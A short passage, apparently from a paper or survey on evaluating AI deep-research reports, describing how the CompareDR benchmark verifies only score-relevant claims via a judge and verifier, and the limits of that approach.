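One way to save money is to check only the claims that could change the verdict. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a judge requests verification when a report's score depends on a particular claim. The verifier reads the cited pages first and does a limited web search only if necessary. This focuses on the claims that matter most to a reader, but the judge has to recognise which claims need checking, and a false claim that looks unremarkable may go unchecked. Verification also feeds into the overall assessment and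 has no separate score, so the benchmark's results don't show how often a cited page supported a claim that the wider search found to be false.
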